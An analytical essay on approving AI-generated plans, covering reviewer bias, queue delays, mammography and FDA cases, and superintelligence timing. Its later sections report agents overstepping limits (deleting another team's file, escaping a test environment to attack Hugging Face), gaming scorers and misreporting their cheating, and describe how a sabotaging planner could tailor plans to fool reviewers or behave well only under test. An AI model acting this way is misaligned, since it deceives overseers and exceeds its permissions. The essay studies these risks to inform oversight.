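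Reviewers may also reject ideas for being unfamiliar. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses that an AI had generated from their own published papers. They favoured hypotheses that resembled their own and cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. Reviewers with these preferences could easily reject a good plan that departs from current practice. But nobody tested the hypotheses, so we don't know whether the unfamiliar ones deserved better ratings.

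### Marking a plan down because an AI wrote it

If the reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment had known which ideas came from the AI, they could have judged them more accurately by subtracting about 1.3 points from each AI idea's overall score. Reviewers who discount an AI's work are making a mistake only if they discount it more than the AI's record justifies.

People sometimes discount algorithms' forecasts too much. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants could earn a bonus by betting on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

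In 2019, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts in their jobs relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered. This is worrying for approval regimes, which usually rely on experienced reviewers.

In a 2023 experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw an AI's estimates of how likely a chest X-ray was to show various diseases. This did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own impressions.

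Doctors did better in a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, in which an AI system summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. The 70 doctors averaged 85% on difficult cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%. The doctors may have overruled some correct advice, but the gap between their scores and the AI's could be due to chance.

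Doctors also accept wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

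Training may not prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received sound advice throughout scored 85%, while those who received advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

Whether rejecting good plans or approving bad ones does more damage depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose a reviewer rejects 10% of an AI's correct recommendations and accepts half of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer makes 18 false rejections and 10 false approvals in every 200 recommendations. If the AI improves until it is right 99% of the time and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, those numbers become about 20 and 1. So if reviewers don't update their opinion of an AI as it improves, a growing share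 of their errors will be false rejections, although a rare false approval could still do more harm than all the false rejections together.

All the medical experiments used cases with a known answer, so researchers could count the errors. A hospital's plan to shorten its waiting list can't be checked against a known answer. We can therefore learn from these experiments how reviewers can go wrong, but not how often they reject good plans of that kind.

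### When plans arrive faster than anyone can read them

A reviewer with perfect judgment would still lose something by being slow. Suppose a reviewer can clear μ plans a day on average, and λ plans arrive. If plans arrive at random and some take much longer to read than others, the simplest model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision, in days, as

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The table uses a reviewer who can clear 10 plans a day.

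| Plans arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | keeps growing | grows by 2 a day |

The wait becomes long well before the reviewer reaches capacity, because an idle hour on a quiet morning can't be used on a busy afternoon. If every plan took the same time to read, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two, but it would still rise steeply as arrivals approached 10.

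Suppose 60% of the plans are good and each good plan is worth $1,000 for every day it is in force. When 8 plans arrive a day, waiting for review loses $2,400 of benefit a day. When 9.5 arrive, the loss is $11,400 a day, almost five times as much, although the number of plans has risen by less than a fifth. If the reviewer could clear 11 plans a day instead of 10, the wait at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from two days to 16 hours.

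When more than 10 plans arrive in a day, there isn't time to read them all, and somebody has to decide what happens to the rest. If 12 arrive each day, rejecting the 2 unread plans loses 1.2 good ones a day on average. By the threshold rule, approving the unread plans is better than rejecting them if a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, but not if a bad plan does twice that much harm. An adversarial planner could also exploit a policy of approving plans unread.

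AI has already lengthened some queues. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Those answers don't show that good ideas are going untested. A backlog can grow because ideas have become easier to produce, and many of them may not be worth testing. The tests are delayed because the scientists lack laboratory time, not because a cautious regulator forbids them, but a patient who needs the treatment waits just as long.

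The queue gets worse when ideas are harder to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free, often as soon as an AI has produced it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. An AI that proposes ten times as many drug targets will mostly lengthen the queue for the laboratory, whereas the same increase in proofs may cause little delay. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest of the urgent questions for policymakers and science funders.

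Even in mathematical fields, people have to decide which results matter. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, even after limiting each author to five papers to hold the number down. The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member, compared with 8 if there had been 800 papers.

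Because of the limit, some work is never reviewed, since an author with six good papers has to leave one out. The organisers judged this worthwhile because too many submissions would make it impossible to discuss any of them meaningfully. They also expect many of the extra papers to be mediocre, so doubling the submissions wouldn't necessarily double the number of good papers. A rejected theorem is still true, and other researchers can use it immediately because STOC posts every submission online. A company or hospital that can't act without permission loses much more when a reviewer falls behind.

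A queue can also hurt people who don't use AI. A human-written plan stuck behind a thousand AI-written ones arrives later than it would have without AI, which is a clear loss, and a planner that produces mostly bad plans can cause it. An AI-written plan that waits a month may still arrive sooner than it would have if nobody had AI to write it.

### Waiting for the Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides data on both the harms and the benefits of delaying AI. The AI reads X-ray images instead of writing plans, but health services still had to decide whether to adopt it before they knew everything about it. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard process or one in which software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted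 suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported the final results in January 2026. At screening, radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found then or in the next two years, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer.

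The researchers had published promising interim results in 2023. Among the first 80,033 women, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Radiologists using AI also had 44% fewer images to read. A health service could have switched to AI then, about two and a half years before the final results.

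If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year waited instead of switching to AI straight after the interim results, it screened about 250,000 women without AI in the meantime. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists in the trial detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI and 262 among 52,872 without it. At those rates, the programme missed about 350 cancers that it would have caught with AI.

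The next screening might have caught many of those cancers, since most Swedish women are invited back after 18 months to two years, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes. The more serious failures are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. For the waiting programme, that difference is equivalent to about 50 extra interval cancers.

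Even that number is uncertain. The trial's margin of error runs from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so the effect of switching early could have been anywhere from about 150 fewer of them to about 80 more. Nobody has reported how many deaths the system prevents, so any count of lives lost to the delay would be a guess.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening, and some may reflect chance differences between the groups. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

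By waiting, health services learned that the lighter workload was reasonably safe. The interim results could not show this, because a cancer that a radiologist misses may take two years to appear. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. They ruled out a rise of more than 18%, so the system passed narrowly. The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in many headlines could still be due to chance.

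The threshold rule suggests that switching in 2023 would have been reasonable. Suppose the new system would prevent 210 interval cancers per million women screened if it is good, as the final figures suggest, and cause 350 more if it is bad, a 20% rise. The threshold is then 350/(350 + 210), or about 63%. A health service that already knew radiologists were finding at least as many cancers as before could well have been more than 63% confident that the new system was good.

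Early release would not have spoiled this trial, as it often does others, because the researchers had finished enrolling women in December 2022 and only needed to follow them up. The results would have arrived on the same date whatever other programmes did, and a programme that had switched could have returned to two readers if the results were bad.

There were still sensible reasons to wait. The researchers tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists, so programmes elsewhere might not get the same result. A service with plenty of radiologists also had less to gain from the lighter workload than one where a shortage was making women wait.

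The delay was mainly the choice of health services, not regulators. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software used in the trial as already FDA-approved and certified for sale in Europe. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists using AI in their national screening programme before the Swedish researchers had finished. Abolishing the approval regime would not have made the health services that held back move sooner.

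### Devices that reach patients first

The US FDA has begun letting some digital health devices reach patients before it has authorised them for their intended use. In a December 2025 notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency invited manufacturers to ask it not to enforce certain requirements, which can include authorisation before sale, the rules for experimental devices, informed consent and ethics board review. MedTech Dive reports that devices based on generative AI are taking part, including one from Limbic that provides cognitive behavioural therapy.

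The exemption is narrow. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas, which cover conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A clinician must supervise the patients, and the FDA intends to check that a device has no potential for serious risk. The manufacturer should have data showing that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help. It must also collect results from patients, share them with the FDA, and use them to apply for full authorisation.

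On 22 July 2026 the FDA named a Dexcom programme as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices. The programme uses glucose readings and AI to guide people with prediabetes or diabetes. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

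For low-risk devices, this is a reasonable way to avoid losing the benefits of a good product while its maker gathers evidence. A bad glucose programme would mostly waste money and time, and patients can stop using it. The harm could be greater in mental health, where a patient might rely on a useless therapy product instead of getting treatment that works. That risk is a strong reason to require supervision by a clinician.

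The pilot's main weakness is that it may produce poor evidence. The Swedish researchers could compare two randomly chosen groups of women. The FDA asks manufacturers for performance goals and a plan for analysing results, but its notice does not require a control group. Many people with depression improve within months without treatment, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so a manufacturer could report impressive results for a therapy product that helped no one. A manufacturer that compared its patients with a randomly chosen group on a waiting list would learn much more.

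Unproven devices could also stay on sale for years, as Makena did after its confirmatory trial failed. The notice asks each manufacturer to propose a timeline for its application and suggests progress reports, for example every six months, but it sets no common date by which an unproven device must leave the market. Medicare imposes some discipline, because the payment scheme linked to the pilot pays for measurable improvements in patients' health and can drop organisations that perform badly.

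The FDA is considering a similar trade for generative-AI devices more widely. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers testing before a device reaches patients and monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks whether it could tolerate more uncertainty at authorisation if strong monitoring followed. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. It did not estimate how many patients have gone without a useful device so far, and no measured figure exists.

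## Does the argument hold if the planner may be adversarial?

The company that sells a drug can influence what other people learn about it, as the history of Vioxx shows, even though the molecule itself can't adjust how it looks to a reviewer.

### The heart attacks missing from an article

Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, in an article mainly about the stomach, where Vioxx did better. The article reported 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

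In fact there had been 20 heart attacks on Vioxx. Merck had stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the three heart attacks missing from the article happened in between. All three patients belonged to a lower-risk group in which the article reported no significant difference between the drugs. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication. The authors replied that they had kept to a cut-off date chosen in advance.

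Three more heart attacks would not have changed the picture much, since 17 against 4 was already alarming. The explanation that naproxen protected the heart probably did more to reassure doctors. Unlike the journal's readers, the FDA knew about the three heart attacks, because Merck had reported them in October 2000. Even so, Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004 and may have killed tens of thousands of people.

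An AI planner would have more freedom to hide harm than Merck had. Merck could decide what to count and how to explain it, but the heart attacks had happened in a randomised trial and somebody could find them. A planner writes the plan, so it can change the substance as well as the presentation, and put the harm where reviewers look least.

### One sabotaged plan among a thousand

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 plans, of which 700 are good and 300 are flawed. Carrying out a good plan gains 10 and carrying out a flawed one loses 20.

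| | Lenient review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 665 (95%) | 420 (60%) |
| Flawed plans approved | 120 (40%) | 15 (5%) |
| Net benefit | 6,650 − 2,400 = 4,250 | 4,200 − 300 = 3,900 |

Lenient review is better by 350. Strict review stops 105 more flawed plans, which saves 2,100, but it also rejects 245 more good ones, which loses 2,450. Critics of the FDA make the same argument about drugs.

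Adding one sabotaged plan to the example introduces a loss of L if that plan is carried out. If lenient review passes it 80% of the time and strict review 30%, the expected net benefit is 4,250 − 0.8L under lenient review and 3,900 − 0.3L under strict review. Strict review is better when 0.5L exceeds 350, which means L must exceed 700, or 35 times the loss from an ordinary flawed plan. A scheduling plan that quietly gave an attacker access to every patient's records could easily be that harmful.

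This result depends heavily on the 30%. An adversarial planner that knows what strict reviewers check can write the plan to satisfy them.

| Chance that strict review passes the sabotaged plan | Loss above which strict review is better |
|---|---|
| 30% | 700 |
| 60% | 1,750 |
| 75% | 7,000 |
| 80% | Never |

In the last row, the planner has tailored its sabotaged plan so well that strict review passes it as often as lenient review does. Strict review then gives no extra protection against sabotage, and the organisation still loses the 245 good plans. It must instead decide whether to use the planner at all. If a sabotaged plan has an 80% chance of passing, lenient review is worse than rejecting everything once L exceeds about 5,300.

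A planner can also get the same result by trying repeatedly. If strict review passes a sabotaged plan 30% of the time and the planner can submit three independent versions, at least one passes 66% of the time. With ten versions, the chance is 97%. Reviewers who explain each rejection make this easier, because the planner learns what to change.

The threshold rule still applies, but an adversarial planner can influence the probability that the reviewer uses in it. A plan may look 95% likely to be good because the planner knew what a good plan should look like.

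The frequency of sabotage matters as much as the harm it does. If only one in a hundred batches of 1,000 plans contains a sabotaged plan, strict review is better only when L exceeds 70,000, even at the original 30%. A reviewer therefore needs some idea of how often AI systems try to get bad work approved.

### How often AI agents cheat

The closest evidence comes from tests for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats by fooling the check on its work or breaking the rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

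*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

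The difference between 0.8% and 8% could affect whether strict review is better. Suppose disguised bad plans reached the organisation in the example at those rates, with the original chances of passing. At 0.8%, there would be about 8 disguised plans for every 1,000 ordinary ones, and strict review would be better if each disguised plan caused a loss of more than about 88. At 8%, there would be 80, and strict review would be better if each caused a loss of more than about 9, which is less than an ordinary flawed plan causes.

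*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every model examined. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Each of the five models had 475 runs, and the share in which they attempted to cheat ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that flagged the cheating may have missed some. It found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

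A setup error made one of the institute's tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable way to find out what they had done, because they did not consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules, and it does not assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive.

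### Why test rates may not carry over

Most of these agents broke the rules of the hacking test to try to finish the task they had been given. An adversarial planner would design its plan to do something its reviewers would never accept. It might also follow the rules on 999 plans and sabotage the one that mattered. Its cheating rate would then be 0.1%, or zero if that plan never came up in testing. A low rate is therefore good evidence that a model seldom takes shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it would never sabotage anything.

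Models may also cheat less often in ordinary work than in tests, since testers choose scenarios where cheating is possible and tempting. An agent that drafts a rota for a hospital ward, for example, may have no scorer to fool. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so tests could overstate or understate the rate of cheating.

How often models cheat depends heavily on their instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. With a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of its records from the same benchmark. Differences in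 the models and settings may explain part of that gap, but two auditors can get very different rates for what sounds like the same behaviour.

Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Gray Swan's rate for a single agent could therefore be much too low for a team.

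The most worrying result of these experiments for an approval regime is that 34% of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Rejecting a sabotaged plan prevents the harm from that plan, but if other planners can read it, some may copy the method, whereas a rejected drug doesn't change how other drugs act.

Something similar has happened outside an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

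Records of real use can't yet replace the tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. It rates 121 as severe and about 41% as causing no real damage. But nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so we can't use them to calculate how often agents misbehave. They also leave out misbehaviour that users didn't notice, which is the kind an adversarial planner would aim for.

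### The lives lost by waiting for superintelligence

The stakes are largest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It might kill everyone if developers launch it and it turns out to be hostile or uncontrollable, but holding back a safe one would leave people dying of diseases it could have cured.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these losses, starting from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

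His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's main model asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch happens after t years, is

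E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk that launching today kills everyone, and r is how fast safety work reduces that risk. The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second term multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years people can then expect to live.

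Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that year's safety work saves more expected life than people lose by dying before the launch. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives this threshold for several cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
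| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Wait 31 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.8 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 19% | 3% |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If progress in reducing the risk is slow, waiting achieves so little that an early launch can be better, and if progress is fast, the wait is short because the work is soon done.

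Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they release it at full scale, because researchers can then study the system itself. Most of the gains would come within about a year. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years.

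He does not think this settles policy. A pause could come too early, drive the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He thinks a pause by the leading developer alone has fewer of these dangers, since it ends when rivals catch up, but the top companies are at most a few months apart.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The 97% figure is fragile because nearly all of the benefit comes centuries from now. When Bostrom discounts later years by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it rises to 72%.

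People may also value extra years less the more of them they have. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, so that a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Without discounting, someone with those preferences should still accept a 93% risk of death for the 1,400 years. With a curvature of 0.9, they should accept a 30% risk. The preferences people show in choices about ordinary medical treatment may be a poor guide to how they would feel about living for a thousand years.

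A more basic problem is that the model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year makes short delays look too harmful. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left because much of the world is young, so most of the deaths come later. At today's actual death rate, and with risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than the model's 19%. That threshold would rise as the people now living grew older, but someone facing a 20% risk today should still wait several years, rather than the eight months the model implies.

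Bostrom's model of safety tests also assumes that the system does not try to pass them. In the model, a system with a 50% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 50% of the time, so the chance of failing depends on the danger, as it does in a drug trial. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass every time, and a decision-maker who followed the model would take each pass as a reason to launch sooner. If hostile systems can do this, the brief pause that Bostrom recommends could make people more confident without making them safer.

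### Who counts, and who gets to decide

All of these calculations take a person-affecting view, which here means they count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Including them could completely change the answer, because extinction would prevent every future life, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom notes that he showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best on this wider view if they make extinction less likely.

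The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this narrowing of the question. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for a reckless conclusion even if he presents it as the result of one perspective, because he chose which perspective to publish first. Häggström also dislikes the focus on people's own well-being, because many people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does consider people's concern for friends and relatives, and thinks it largely cancels out between young and old, but he counts only relatives who are already alive.

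Häggström's argument about consent is the strongest objection to the comparison with surgery. A patient with heart disease can refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that somebody else launched. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's analysis gives a reason to ask them, since he finds that old and sick people should usually want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. An 85-year-old might gain from a launch next year that carried a 20% risk, while a healthy child would do better to wait.

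None of this refutes Bostrom's main point that people alive today could lose a great deal from a long delay. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, but he offers no survey. A terminally ill person might answer differently. Häggström worries most that politicians will treat the model's results as instructions. Bostrom's disclaimers may not prevent that, since a figure like 97% is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

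### The case for waiting until 2040

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a much longer delay. The project is a nonprofit research group that earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In the new scenario, which the group does not present as a forecast, the United States and China intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

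The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI more slowly and let outsiders check nearly everything they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told Axios in *First look* that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, explains how this would work. The two governments would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that each side could inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, with AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. Those systems would then spend years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

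This plan broadly resembles Bostrom's advice, because both would build very capable AI and then hold back before the last step. They differ mainly over how long to wait. The AI Futures Project also worries about waiting too long. The agreement between the two countries might collapse, better chips and methods might make dangerous AI possible on ordinary hardware, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might overtake everyone. The group estimates that this last outcome would take more than ten years, which is one reason the plan does not last for fifty.

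A ten-year delay would still lose very many lives if superintelligence could prevent most deaths. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die in that time, or nearly 8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it would save more people now alive than not delaying only if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by roughly 8 percentage points or somewhat less. A reduction from 20% to 5% would easily be enough, but one from 5% to 1% would not, unless we also count future generations.

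The true loss would probably be smaller, because the plan holds back only some of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's forecast is that AI below the limit will cure cancer by about 2035, and that the economy will grow by double-digit or even triple-digit percentages a year. If that happened, a longer wait would also be better under Bostrom's model. In his example, medicine cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, and waiting 50 years for superintelligence then carries less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now.

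Bostrom doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, partly because new treatments must go through long clinical trials. Slow drug approval therefore also makes delaying superintelligence more harmful, since patients can't use the cures that weaker AI has already found.

The plan also depends on AI systems that may be adversarial. Governments would ask billions of them to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and then people would have to decide whether to trust the results. AISI warns that cheating would be especially dangerous in safety research because success is hard to verify. If the systems sabotaged the research, ten years of it might reduce the risk much less than people believed.

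The AI Futures Project proposes containing the systems without assuming they are trustworthy. They would stay in guarded data centres with connections too slow to copy them out. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. This is a much better defence than reading the plans more strictly. But it depends on monitors being able to recognise misbehaviour, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make misbehaviour recognisable are weakening. Containment also does less to stop a subtly flawed safety method that people approve and carry out themselves.

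Many critics reject the plan because they think superintelligence is not coming soon, so they see no reason to accept a heavy burden to slow it down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes this as the loudest objection. The AI Futures Project now expects faster progress than it did before, and said in a November 2026 update that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, looked likely in 2027.

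If the critics are right, a limit on superintelligence would do little harm by itself, because no company would reach it. But chip licences and data centre inspections would still slow down ordinary products, and the patients or businesses waiting for them would lose out with no gain in safety. If the AI Futures Project is right, governments have perhaps a year to build an inspection system that Astral Codex Ten expects to take one or two.

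## How can an approval regime reject fewer good plans without passing more bad ones?

A reviewer who only moves the approval threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. For example, a reviewer might approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, with the scores for each kind following bell curves of the same width. Lowering the threshold until 90% of good plans pass would also pass about 34% of bad ones, while raising it until only 10% of bad plans pass would leave only about 66% of good ones approved. To pass 90% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones, the reviewer needs more information, a better test or help from other reviewers.

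### Adding reviewers

Whether extra reviewers help depends on how many of them have to agree. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled an organisation in which n people judge each project and at least k of them must approve it. If they judge independently, and each approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the organisation accepts it with probability

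h(k, n) = Σ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

(They call rejecting a good project a Type I error, which is the reverse of drug statisticians' usage.)

The table applies the formula to reviewers who each approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. The last column uses the earlier example of an organisation with 700 good plans, each worth 10, and 300 bad ones, each losing 20.

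| Rule | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | 4,400 |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 4% | 4,240 |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 36% | 4,560 |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 10% | 5,648 |

Requiring both approvals, or accepting either, still trades one error for the other. A majority of three cuts both.

Under the majority rule, a third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens with 32% of plans, so each plan takes 2.32 readings on average instead of one. The rule gains 1,248 for 1,320 extra readings, so it is worthwhile if a reading costs less than about a tenth of what a good plan is worth. The extra readings also lengthen the queue.

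The best rule also depends on the plans. Sah and Stiglitz show that if a reviewer is as likely to reject a good plan as to approve a bad one, majority rule is best when the average plan breaks even, and requiring more agreement can be better when plans are worse. If only 300 of the 1,000 plans were good, requiring all three reviewers to approve would be worth 1,424, compared with 1,232 for a majority.

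A majority vote can backfire against an adversarial planner, because it amplifies whichever way most reviewers lean. If a sabotaged plan fools each reviewer 30% of the time, it gets past two of three only 22% of the time. But if the planner tailors it to fool each reviewer 60% of the time, it gets past the majority 65% of the time, so a single reviewer would be slightly safer. Requiring all three to approve would cut the sabotaged plan's chance of passing to 22%, but would also cut the share of good plans that pass to 51%. A sensible compromise is to judge a plan's quality by majority vote and let any one reviewer block it on suspicion of sabotage.

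### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

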